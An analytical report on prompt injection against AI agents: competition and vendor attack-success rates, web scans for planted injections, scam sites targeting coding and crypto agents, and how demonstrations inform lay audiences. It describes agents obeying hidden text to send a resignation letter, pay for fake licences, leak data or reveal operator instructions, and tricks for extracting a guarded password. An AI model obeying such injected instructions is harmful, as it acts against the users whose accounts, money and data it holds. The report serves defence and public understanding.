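The organisers describe their rates as an upper bound on these agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because entrants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. An outside attacker would rarely know that much. But the bound applies only to these participants, and a more skilled attacker with the same information could exceed it. In *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, CAISI, which helped with the analysis, recommends such competitions mainly for models that already resist known attacks in fixed tests.

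### The models of summer and autumn 2026

All 13 of those models are now old, and their successors do much better in their developers' tests. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, made its largest improvement over Opus 4.8 in resisting injections, across coding, computer use and browsing. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios. In a Gray Swan test that allowed 15 attempts, the attack success rate was 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Opus 5.

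Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is good evidence of progress, but it does not establish immunity. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of the situations a browser agent meets, the agent could still be vulnerable in up to 2.3% of such situations (1 − 0.05^(1/129), at 95% confidence). But the scenarios were chosen, not randomly sampled, and the attacks came from particular attackers with a limited number of attempts.

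GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated red-teaming agent, attacked GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the model withstood 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23%, presumably for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The attack success rate per attempt therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.99% of direct injections.

OpenAI also trained Astra against GPT-Red, so part of the gain may be specific to that attacker's methods. For its fixed jailbreak tests, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training. It does not say whether it did the same for the injection test, or whether its production safeguards were active. A low attack success rate against GPT-Red is therefore weaker evidence of resistance to human attackers than the same rate in a public competition would be.

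The importance of a 0.21% success rate depends on the attack. Under the formula, an attacker targeting one mailbox would need 330 attempts for an even chance of success, and probably more in practice, because success rates vary by scenario. If the same average rate applies, sending one email to each of 10,000 assistants would produce an expected 21 successes. This figure is the number of attempts multiplied by the average rate, so it holds even if the attempts are not independent. Few criminals will write injections as well as GPT-Red does, but they can copy one that works.

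Improvement from model to model is hard to track because the tests keep changing. When Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 resists injections better than Sonnet 4.6, it had assessed Sonnet 5 partly on a new benchmark. OpenAI has retired two of its older injection tests because recent models score too well on them for the results to be informative. An attack success rate of 2% in one year and 2% in the next may therefore come from tests of different difficulty.

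### What fixed tests leave out

Adaptive attacks have broken defences that looked strong in fixed tests. In CAISI's experiments, the strongest existing attack in AgentDojo succeeded against the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 11% of cases. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then had red-teamers develop attacks for that model, using some of the user tasks in AgentDojo's office environment. The best new attack succeeded in 81% of cases on office tasks the red-teamers had not used. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's travel, banking and Slack environments, so their success did not depend only on details of the office tasks.

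Old attacks written by people can also succeed against a model that has learned to resist templated ones. Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed emails from the LLMail-Inject competition on models that had not been part of it, without adjusting the emails for those models. Against Meta SecAlign, which was trained to resist injections and had allowed fewer than 5% of attacks on earlier benchmarks, 32% of the emails succeeded. The rate for GPT-5 was 22.8%, compared with at most 0.2% on earlier agent benchmarks.

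Newer models resist attacks better, though not completely. Abdelnabi and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to write 500 new attacks based on the techniques that had worked in the competition. Ninety succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini and ten against GPT-5.2, with one attempt each and no refinement. These figures measure whether the old techniques still work, but a determined attacker would also revise the attacks that failed.

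Part of the problem is that common agent benchmarks don't cover every kind of attack. They use only two to four of the six PIAtlas classes, and they also miss some combinations of attack properties. Chang and colleagues examined 36 pairs of distinctions, each with four possible combinations of values, for a total of 144. Nine benchmarks together omit 19 of these combinations (13%).

The measured success rate depends as much on how common each type of attack is in the test set as on which types are included. For example, a detector that stopped every plainly worded attack and missed every obfuscated one would let through 5% of the templates from curated benchmarks, but 69% of those sampled from LLMail-Inject. The people in that competition were facing detectors and had good reason to disguise their text, so 69% should not be expected everywhere, though an attacker who knows that a detector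 screens the mail has the same reason.

CAISI's 57% average hides wide differences in success rate and harm among the five requests behind it. The requests ranged from sending a harmless email to emailing out the user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. Stealing a large amount of data had a low success rate but would be serious enough to guard against anyway. Downloading and running a malicious script had a high success rate, and a single success could give the attacker control of the machine. CAISI therefore recommends reporting the rate for each request alongside the average.

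## Do the demonstrated attacks happen outside demonstrations?

People do plant injections outside tests and conferences. Researchers have found thousands on public web pages, most of them jokes, protests against automated scraping, or self-promotion. A small number are written to make an agent send money, reveal secrets, or delete files. A search of web pages cannot show whether any agent obeys them.

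### Two searches of the public web

Google searched several snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive that stores 2 to 3 billion pages a month. It looked for stock prompt-injection phrases, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. Gemini then classified the intent of each match, and Google's researchers checked the results by hand. Most of the matches were papers and articles explaining prompt injection. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google published no counts, so the rise could have been from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300, and outsiders can't tell whether it exceeds the ordinary variation between snapshots.

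For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 archive, some 1.2 billion addresses, for 3,963 phrases. Of the 27,860 matches, 12,075 were real injections, on 9,676 pages, or roughly one page in 124,000. The larger total in their abstract, about 15,300, includes results from Censys and Shodan, two search services for internet-connected machines. They queried those services directly for injections, so only the archive results can be used to estimate how common injections are.

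Those 12,075 injections came from 285 hosts. In the combined collection, one template telling the model to write a story appears 1,463 times on two hosts. A single site owner can therefore shift the total by adding a hidden line to every page, which is another reason to be careful with Google's 32%.

Both searches probably missed many injections. They relied on known phrases, so an instruction reworded to get past a detector would probably have escaped them too. Khodayari and colleagues add that their method can miss injections in other languages, in images, and on pages that show them only to AI agents. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media and all private email, the channel in the running example.

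### Jokes, protests, adverts and attacks

Khodayari and colleagues sorted their combined collection of 15,387 injections by purpose. One injection can appear in more than one row.

| What the text tries to get | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Useless output, such as random numbers | 8,469 | 1,840 |
| Protection of personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| A reply that reveals the visitor as an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
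| A new task with no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promotion of a product, person or source | 1,521 | 139 |
| System or database commands, such as deleting files | 157 | 24 |
| Secrets or the operator's instructions | 13 | 10 |

Only four of the 13 in the last row ask for secrets. The other nine try to make the model reveal its operator's instructions.

Khodayari and colleagues class the useless-output texts as offensive, but many could equally be protests by site owners who don't want machines copying their sites. Site operators placed 78% of the injections on their own sites, while 1.4% came through visitors' comments and similar contributions, where an outsider plants text on somebody else's page. Most of the injections the scan found are therefore quite unlike the stranger's email.

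Google found a similar mixture. Some site owners hid instructions to change an assistant's tone, and others hid instructions to recommend their business over its rivals. One tried to lure AI visitors to a page that never finishes loading. Google found only a few attempts at data theft, and the example it published was a site author's experiment. Several pages contained commands to delete the user's files, but Google thought these were unlikely to work. It saw no significant use of the more advanced data-theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025.

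The security company Forcepoint takes a darker view in Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, which treats all ten texts it describes from live sites as attacks. Some clearly would be if an agent obeyed them. One specifies a $5,000 PayPal payment, another directs donations to a payment link, and a third contains a command to delete files. But another claims that the copyright owner forbids any answer and asks for a poem about corn instead, which looks like a site owner's protest. A text that promotes a site's author also demands the word "cows" over and over. Sewani interprets the label "AI funnies" on one hidden comment as camouflage, but a joke is the simpler explanation. Even the text that asks for an API key may be part of a puzzle, because it also tells the model not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the hidden answer in a hacking contest.

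Sewani also argues that templates shared across sites suggest organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues found even more reuse, with 54 templates covering 95% of their collection, but no evidence of coordination. People copying a well-known joke would produce the same pattern. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which compares the Google and Forcepoint reports, notes that neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

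### Sites built to cheat agents

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from another security company, Zscaler, offers better evidence of criminal intent. The report describes a site posing as the documentation for a Python library. The site's owner filled it with search terms so that a coding agent looking for help with an error might find it. Text positioned off the visible page, and repeated in data meant for search engines, tells the agent that it can fix the error by buying a $3 licence key. The agent can pay by card or send about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency, to a fixed address. After a crypto payment, the site produces a fake key. Zscaler traced ten code repositories under one GitHub account to this site and others like it.

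A second site imitates DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. It contains hidden instructions for models to rank it as the official site. Businesses use the same technique to promote themselves.

In December 2025, Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, reported a scam aimed at an AI system that reviews advertisements. Its report, *Fooling AI Agents*, describes a page selling "military glasses" with a false discount and invented comments. The page includes hidden text saying that a compliance team has already approved it.

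### From a planted text to an obedient agent

A scan establishes only that these texts are present. For one to do harm, an agent has to visit the page, its software has to pass the hidden part to the model, and the model has to follow the instructions. The agent also needs a tool that can carry out the request, and nothing else can block it.

Khodayari and colleagues took 100 distinct injections from their collection and asked 13 models to summarise the pages, giving each page in four formats. The models followed the injected text in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 3.9% for plain text, with all the page's markup removed, and 1.1% for HTML, where the model could see signs that the text was hidden. Small models given plain text had the highest rate, at 8%. The HTML rate is probably slightly too low, because about a fifth of those runs failed, either because the page was too long or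 for some other reason. The models had no tools, so an injection could make them write random numbers in a summary but could not make them send money.

Zscaler gave its test agent a payment tool. With no spending limit, four of 26 models paid for the fake licence: two older Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. No model accepted the fake DeBank site when the agent also had the real one for comparison. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake in one set-up and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in another. Zscaler calls these results "measurable real-world impact", which overstates them, because the tests ran in a sandbox with no real money.

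Anyone can see the payments sent to the scammer's cryptocurrency address, which allows a rare, partial check on whether agents paid. Zscaler reports that the address had received payments, but for larger amounts than the site asks for, possibly from earlier scams. Those payments don't support the idea that agents were buying the fake licence with cryptocurrency. Card payments would not appear there.

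Unit 42 grades attacks by what the attacker intends, partly because defenders have little information about which ones succeed. It therefore rates a command that destroys data "critical" based on what would happen if an agent carried it out. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which this kind of attack had succeeded against a working ad-review system.

### What would count as confirmed harm

A confirmed case requires a victim and evidence that an agent caused the victim's loss by following injected text. Google, Khodayari and colleagues, Sewani, and Zscaler all document attempts, but none identifies a victim. Sewani concludes that "a real-world action executes" in all ten of his cases, but he does not show any agent executing such an action.

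Disclosures such as EchoLeak and the GitHub attack are stronger evidence of vulnerability, because researchers made commercial products leak data. A criminal could have done the same, but the researchers carried out these attacks themselves, so the disclosures aren't evidence that any criminal did.

Incident records can blur this distinction. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in an online incident monitor, covers the two Zscaler campaigns. According to its AI-generated summary, the campaigns resulted in financial losses. But Zscaler found no victims, and the only agent payments it reported were made in the sandbox.

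The lack of victims in these reports is weak evidence that there are none, because web researchers can see the pages but not the bank accounts or mailboxes of the people whose agents visited them.

### First in the vote, scarce in the records

OWASP again ranked prompt injection first in its 2026 list, which it describes as grounded in thousands of real-world incidents (OWASP, 2026). Infosecurity Magazine, however, reports that relatively few of the recorded incidents involved prompt injection. Cyber Security News counts 7,714 incidents, taken from public vulnerability databases and repositories of AI harms, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. It says OWASP gave the community vote a weight of roughly 75% and the incident data 25%.

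The weights go a long way towards explaining how both can be true. Suppose that OWASP combined the two as a simple average, with the vote V and the incident data D each on a scale from 0 to 1:

score = 0.75V + 0.25D.

A risk with full support in the vote and no incidents would score 0.75. A rival with the highest possible incident score would need a vote score above two-thirds to beat it. First place therefore mostly reflects what practitioners worry about. Invicti (2026), a security vendor, quotes an acknowledgement in the list that the vote and the data "parted ways in specific, useful places".

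Vulnerability databases record flaws, many of which researchers find and vendors fix before anyone is harmed. EchoLeak has an entry in one such database. The 7,714 "incidents" are therefore not a count of victims, and a larger share for prompt injection would not by itself have shown more harm.

Cyber Security News explains that prompt injection ranks first because any point where a model takes in untrusted text remains open to attack. That makes the ranking a sensible basis for deciding what developers should defend, but not for estimating how often attacks succeed.

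### Why there might be so few recorded cases

Some attacks may go unreported because nobody notices them. About 87% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found were invisible to a person viewing the page, and an assistant that leaks the meeting notes can still produce a good summary. Copilot's audit log reportedly omitted changes to its memory. These facts show how a theft could escape notice, but not how many thefts have.

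Other injections may be recorded under another name. In the inbox case, an investigator would find an email that the user's own assistant had sent with the user's permission, and would need the original message to trace the cause. The investigator might then record the incident as a disclosure of sensitive information, which is second on OWASP's list, or as excessive agency, meaning that the application had more power than it needed. ReversingLabs reports that excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in 2026, but it is unknown whether misclassified injections contributed to that rise. About 14% of the records in OWASP's collection had too little detail to classify.

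Defences are probably part of the reason criminals have made so little visible progress. The closed-source models in Khodayari and colleagues' test followed injected text in 0.6% of runs, and 22 of the 26 models Zscaler tested did not pay. But most injected text on the web is crude and easy to resist. People who could adapt their attacks did far better against many models of the same generation in the public competitions, so defences can't be the whole explanation.

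The most directly supported explanation is that attackers have had easier ways to make money. Google argues that they weigh effort against reward, and that injection used to be difficult and unreliable because even a compromised agent often failed to carry out the malicious action. Its scans did not find the better of the published attacks, which fits this explanation, since the methods were freely available and hardly anyone copied them. Google expects this to change as agents become more capable and attackers automate their own work. The fake Python library may be an early sign, although its page shows human visitors the same demand for payment, so its owner was evidently not ready to depend on agents alone.

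## How are demonstrations used with non-specialists, and do they inform them?

Few people outside the field will knowingly encounter a prompt injection. If they hear of the problem, they probably do so through a news story, a company's announcement, a game or a staged attack. These make the risk easier to picture, but there is little evidence on whether they help people judge it.

### An out-of-office reply that became a resignation

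OpenAI's December 2025 post on the Atlas browser includes a demonstration that is easy for a general reader to follow. An email in the user's inbox contained injected text telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the resignation instead of writing the reply.

A language model wrote this attack. OpenAI had trained the model to attack Atlas by rewarding it when it succeeded. The model could try a text on a simulated copy of the agent, read the agent's full reasoning, and revise the text before settling on a final version. Outside attackers cannot see that reasoning, so the demonstration shows what an unusually well-informed attacker could do.

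OpenAI responded by training the agent against such attacks, strengthening the safeguards around it and sending the new version to all Atlas users. The post doesn't include the number of attempts or the success rate. According to Tech Digest, a technology news site, OpenAI said the updated safeguards blocked the attack, but a spokesperson declined to say whether successful injections had measurably fallen.

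The post ends by advising users to stay logged out where possible, check confirmation requests carefully, and avoid broad requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed". Most of this would not have helped the user in the demonstration, who needed to be logged in to the mailbox and had made a narrow request. Only checking the confirmation request could have stopped the resignation email, because OpenAI designed the agent to ask before sending an email. The text of the post doesn't state whether the agent asked. If it did, the user might still have approved the email, as most testers in Anthropic's study of permission prompts approved a dangerous command.

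### News stories, games and classes

Nolan (2025) reported on the post in Fortune, in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*. The headline led with the admission that the problem may never be fully solved, while the post was mainly about a new defence. Both are accurate, but someone who read only the headline would learn that the risk may be permanent but not how to reduce it.

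Two months earlier, Fortune (2025) described attacks on Atlas that users had posted on social media. One user hid commands in buttons that copied text to the clipboard. A reporter who relies on such posts sees the attempts that worked and usually cannot count the failures.

Games let people try an attack themselves. In Gandalf, made by the security company Lakera, the player tries to get a password out of a language model. According to *Foundation Model Self-Play* (2025), a research paper that uses the game, the operator's instructions contain the password and tell the model to keep it secret, and programs check both the player's message and the model's reply. In each round, the player sends one message, reads one reply and guesses the password. If asking directly fails, the player might ask for a rhyme for the password or one of its letters, which a filter looking for the whole password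 could miss.

Players of the game Gandalf learn why it is hard to block attacks by their wording. Damianakis and Psounis found that all nine categories used to sort players' attempts describe how an attack is constructed. But the player types the attack, so this is direct injection, and the model has no mailbox that an attacker could steal from. Someone could win without learning that a stranger can attack their assistant by email, or that removing a permission can limit the damage.

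Players also learn to attack. *What Victims Take Away* (2026) analyses 563,349 attacks from a game in which people tried to take money from each other's accounts. The designers let players read every attack against them so that they could repair their defences, but players also reused those attacks, favouring the ones scored as successes. They were volunteers in a game that rewards attacking, so a lay audience might behave differently. Still, the result is a reason to explain the mechanism to a general audience without showing the text of a working attack.

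Classes range from exercises to short public sessions. TryHackMe, an online security-training company, offered a prompt injection demonstration that Underhill covered in *AI Attacks Are Evolving* (2026). In *Watch Us Hijack an AI Agent Live*, Stahl and Mitchell promise to teach viewers how to spot an injection, which they describe as an attack that needs no code or technical skill. The same page advertises their course on securing agents.

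### What legislators have seen

In February 2025, teams from 14 universities demonstrated AI risks in a House office building in Washington. The Center for AI Policy, which organised the event, reports in *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress in First-of-its-Kind Tech Exhibition* (2025) that Representative Bill Foster and congressional staff tried tools that designed viruses, faked voices and misrepresented drone deployments. It hoped the event would motivate Congress to pass legislation.

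One exhibit came from MAIA, an AI safety group at MIT. *Congressional Exhibition on Advanced AI, Feb 2025* describes the group's program, which gathered public information about a business, then phoned it and conversed in a synthetic voice. The team planned to play recordings of calls to businesses that had volunteered, and to make a live call if feasible. It warned that fake constituents could flood congressional offices with similar calls, and recommended mandatory watermarks for synthetic voices. Staff could therefore see how the technology might affect their own offices and how a law they might help write could address it.

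CivAI, a non-profit, has shown its AI demonstrations to state lawmakers, staff at NIST and police around Washington, according to Pluribus News. A security official in Arizona passed one on to election officials in the state's 15 counties. The demonstration in CivAI's *AI agents can present our AI demos* is about election interference. In April 2026, members of the House saw "jailbroken" AI behind closed doors, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *ICYMI—Politico* (2026). The presenters study how extremists use models without safeguards.

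These demonstrations covered jailbreaking, deepfakes and other misuse, not prompt injection. This matters for policy because a legislator who has watched someone misuse a jailbroken model may conclude that models should refuse more requests. More refusals would do little to protect the email assistant from prompt injection, because sending the meeting notes breaks no safety rule.

### From technical terms to a decision

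A presenter explaining the inbox attack to outsiders can do without "context", "tool call" and "indirect injection". The audience needs a task they recognise, a loss they can see and a decision they can make. The loss and the decision should depend on who is watching, as in these illustrations:

| Audience | Familiar task | Visible loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | Summarise this morning's mail | The meeting notes appear in a stranger's mailbox | Whether to approve an email the assistant wants to send |
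| Executives | Sort customers' complaints | A customer list leaves the company | Whether the assistant needs permission to send mail at all |
| Legislators | Summarise letters from constituents | A constituent's medical details leak | Whether vendors should have to report test results and incidents |

Executives have to decide whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable for the job they want an assistant to do. That decision is easy to leave out of a demonstration, because the attack makes a good ending by itself. But an executive who learns only that an assistant can leak data may ban it, or buy a product that promises to solve the problem. David C, of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, tells buyers to beware of anything that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

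### Which comparisons help?

David C objects that comparing prompt injection with SQL injection raises false hopes of a cure, and has noticed that even professionals with web security experience assume the two are alike. The comparison is also useless for most lay audiences, because they have never heard of SQL.

The history of SQL injection helps non-specialists more than its mechanism does. David C recalls that attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. Years of breaches led to safer defaults. He fears that companies are now building AI into most applications just as carelessly. An executive can follow that history without knowing what a database query is, but the presenter needs to add that prompt injection has no equivalent fix.

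Comparing the model to a gullible assistant is more natural, and it conveys that an attacker can succeed with words alone. But it also suggests that the model misjudges people the way a naive employee does. David C points out that a model doesn't understand text as a person does. A human assistant asked for a summary would probably find it odd to start mailing documents to a stranger, and couldn't read instructions in invisible characters. Text that fools one copy of a model may also fool thousands of others, whereas a human assistant works in only one office.

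People and agents can fall for the same attack for different reasons. In *The Obvious Invisible Threat*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) put malicious instructions in privacy policies that appeared while an agent or a person was completing a task on a website. The attack succeeded 66% to 74% of the time against agents using GPT-4o, Claude and DeepSeek models that are now old. Of the 39 human participants, 97.4% also consented to the malicious policies. The researchers explain that agents give small print the same weight as everything else on the page, whereas people tend to overlook it. A supervisor who skips the small print is therefore unlikely to notice when an agent follows malicious instructions in it.

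OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams, which sets a realistic expectation that defences can improve without ending the problem. The comparison misleads if people conclude that they should watch for suspicious emails, because the user may never open the email that attacked the assistant. Li, Dai and colleagues argue in *Are You Sure?* (2026) that someone who gets a phishing email is at least in a position to be suspicious, whereas someone who has delegated a task mainly wants to know whether it is done.

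David C's own suggestion, an "inherently confusable deputy", is accurate, but non-specialists would need it explained. A presenter could describe an assistant who holds the user's keys and cannot reliably tell who wrote each note on the desk. This comparison still makes the model sound like a person, but it leads to the useful question of how many keys to hand over.

### What people notice, and what they learn

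There seems to be no published study of what non-specialists learn from watching a prompt injection demonstration. The closest evidence is research on how people use agents, how they respond to warnings, and whether security training works.

People start with a vague idea of what agents do. Participants interviewed for *PrivWeb* (2025) had not read the privacy policies and were unsure how web agents handled their data. They worried about agents collecting personal information and about the intentions of the companies behind them. Interviews like these can show how people think about a risk, but not how common each belief is. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), a survey of regular users' habits, concludes that the conditions for prompt injection described in academic work arise in ordinary use.

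In the most relevant experiment, Li and colleagues gave 303 people realistic tasks with an AI agent, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email, without telling them that the agent was compromised. Each person did three of nine tasks. Participants saw a single notice at the start, a reminder beside every answer, or an alert that interrupted them when the agent's output was suspicious. Afterwards the researchers asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

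| Warning | Noticed something unusual |
|---|---|
| Notice at the start | 8.6% |
| Reminder beside each answer | 20.0% |
| Interrupting alert | 25.0% |

The alert helped most when people could easily check the agent's work. In a web-search task, the share who noticed rose from 9.8% with the opening notice to 50% with the alert. In the email task, where the agent leaked information in a reply and deleted the evidence, it rose only from 9.3% to 15%.

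More than 90% of the people who noticed an attack while using the reminder or the alert said they would be more cautious in future. Li and colleagues conclude that experiencing a simulated attack teaches people effectively. The evidence for this is thin, because the figure covers only the minority who noticed and records what they said immediately afterwards, with no follow-up. The study also had no group whose agent worked properly, so it is unclear how many people would have reported something unusual anyway, especially after repeated warnings. The paper also gives inconsistent sizes for the three groups, which makes the comparison between warnings less reliable.

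Many of the people who missed the attack ended the study trusting agents more. Some took the warnings as a sign that the system was well protected. Similarly, in a smaller study by Chen and colleagues, participants were no less willing to delegate tasks to an agent after completing tasks that contained attacks, perhaps because they had not noticed the attacks. A presenter who lets people use a compromised assistant should therefore always tell them what happened. A vendor's demonstration that ends with a safeguard catching the attack might also reassure people too much, though neither study tested that.

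*Safety Nudges* (2026) offers a more modest reason for optimism. Over two weeks, people used chatbots first without and then with a tool that flagged risky answers. With the tool, they examined individual answers more carefully, but their overall trust in chatbots barely changed, and some took the absence of a flag as reassurance. The study had no separate control group and involved chatbots, not agents. Its results support warnings during use more than they support a one-off talk.

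### Fear and phishing training

Research on fear appeals, which are messages meant to frighten people into protecting themselves, suggests that a threat alone is not enough. *Fear Appeals and Information Security Behaviors* (Johnston and Warkentin, 2010) tested a warning about spyware on people at a university. The warning's effect on their intentions depended partly on whether they believed that the recommended protection worked and that they could use it. The experiment did not measure later behaviour, and protective software is a simpler remedy than anything available against prompt injection. Still, the result suggests that a frightening demonstration should end with an effective step that the audience can take.

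Phishing training has been tested much more rigorously. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, ran a randomised trial with more than 19,500 employees of a large healthcare organisation. They sent ten simulated phishing emails over eight months, and employees who fell for one received a lesson unless they were in the control group. Training lowered the failure rate by less than two percentage points. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2022), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. They found that training people who had just clicked did not make them more resilient and may have made them more vulnerable.

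Phishing exercises also let people experience a harmless attack, but in these trials the researchers recorded what people did next. The results are a strong reason to doubt the 90% who promised more caution. They apply best to demonstrations that aim to make users vigilant. If anything, vigilance should be harder with an agent, since the user may never see the hostile message.

They carry over less well to demonstrations that ask for a single decision. An administrator who removes the sending tool from an assistant needs to be persuaded only once, and the protection remains after everyone has forgotten the talk. This is an inference that should be tested.

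A trial of whether demonstrations inform non-specialists would not be hard to run. *Think First, Verify Always* (2025) randomly assigned 151 American adults to a three-minute lesson on AI-related threats, such as AI-written phishing, or to a control group, then tested their decisions. The test measured only the lesson's immediate effect. A similar trial could show one group an injection demonstration and give another a plain written explanation, then check a month later which permissions each group had given their assistants.

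### Are dramatic hacks misleading?

Critics of staged attacks mainly complain that presenters choose the worst case and often have something to sell. Both complaints are fair, and they apply beyond security conferences. Stahl and Mitchell have a course to sell, and OpenAI benefits from showing an attack that it found and fixed itself.

Accounts of an attack can become more dramatic as they spread. Zenity's "0click" attack on Cursor required a request from the user, but The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* reported that it worked without any user action. The Center for AI Policy's press release mentioned tools that "misrepresented drone deployments", but a later summary on the center's website said that visitors had seen how AI can "seize control of armed drones". The two may describe different exhibits, but a staff member who read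 only the summary would get a much more alarming picture.

Defenders reply that demonstrations get flaws repaired, but the Zenity case only partly supports this. Zenity listed the Salesforce Einstein flaw as unfixed, although The Decoder reports that Salesforce says it fixed the flaw on 11 July, before the talk. If so, the private report prompted the repair, perhaps helped by the approaching conference, and the audience received outdated information.

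The 2015 Jeep hack is a better test because its consequences are known. Security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the internet while Andy Greenberg, a reporter for Wired, was driving it on a highway in St. Louis. They disabled the transmission, and the car slowed to a crawl in traffic. Greenberg had agreed to the experiment but did not know exactly what they would do. Three days after Wired published his article, Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles.

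The researchers had told Fiat Chrysler about the flaw months earlier. The company had already released a software update, but owners had to install it from a USB stick or visit a dealer. Publicity seems to have turned this optional repair into a recall, even though the company knew of no accidents caused by such an attack.

However, drama alone does not explain the recall. Two years earlier, the same researchers had used laptops plugged into a Ford and a Toyota to interfere with the cars while Greenberg drove. That was also alarming to watch, but no recall followed. The manufacturers could reasonably answer that the attacker had to be inside the car. The Jeep attack worked from miles away on a widely owned model, and a regulator had authority over vehicle safety.

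The reply to the critics therefore holds best when a demonstration identifies a realistic attack route that someone can close. Some agent flaws fit that description, such as an image request that carries data out, but others do not. OpenAI could update every Atlas user without a recall, but training the agent against known attacks only makes the next one less likely to work. The Jeep case also does not justify recklessness, since other drivers on the highway had not agreed to take part and an injection demonstration needs only a test mailbox.

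### What to tell the audience

*Pwn the Enterprise* is a reasonable model for disclosure because it lists who is vulnerable to each attack, what the victim has to do and whether the vendor has fixed the flaw. A presenter speaking to a lay audience should also explain how many attempts the attack took, what permissions the agent had and which safeguards were in place, because a polished demonstration can leave out a lot, as the Atlas post shows.

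| What to disclose | What to say | In OpenAI's Atlas post |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | How many runs succeeded, out of how many, and how the attacker found the text | No counts, but a clear account of how the automated attacker worked |
| Permissions | What the agent could read and do without asking | The agent can act in the browser as the user would |
| Safeguards | Which were on, and whether the agent asked for confirmation | Not stated for the demonstration |
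| Repair | What changed, when, who says so, and whether a reworded attack still works | An updated model and safeguards, with a warning that the wider problem remains |
| Action | A step that would have prevented this particular loss | General advice, most of which would not have prevented the resignation |

A presenter can explain all of this without technical language. Before showing the inbox attack, the presenter could say that the assistant sent the notes in 6 of 20 attempts last week, that it had permission to send mail without asking, and that its detector was switched on. After the attack, the presenter could remove the sending permission and run the same email again to show that the notes are not sent. The presenter could then advise users to remove that permission from any assistant that only needs to read mail, and to check the recipient's address before approving mail from an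 assistant that needs to send it.
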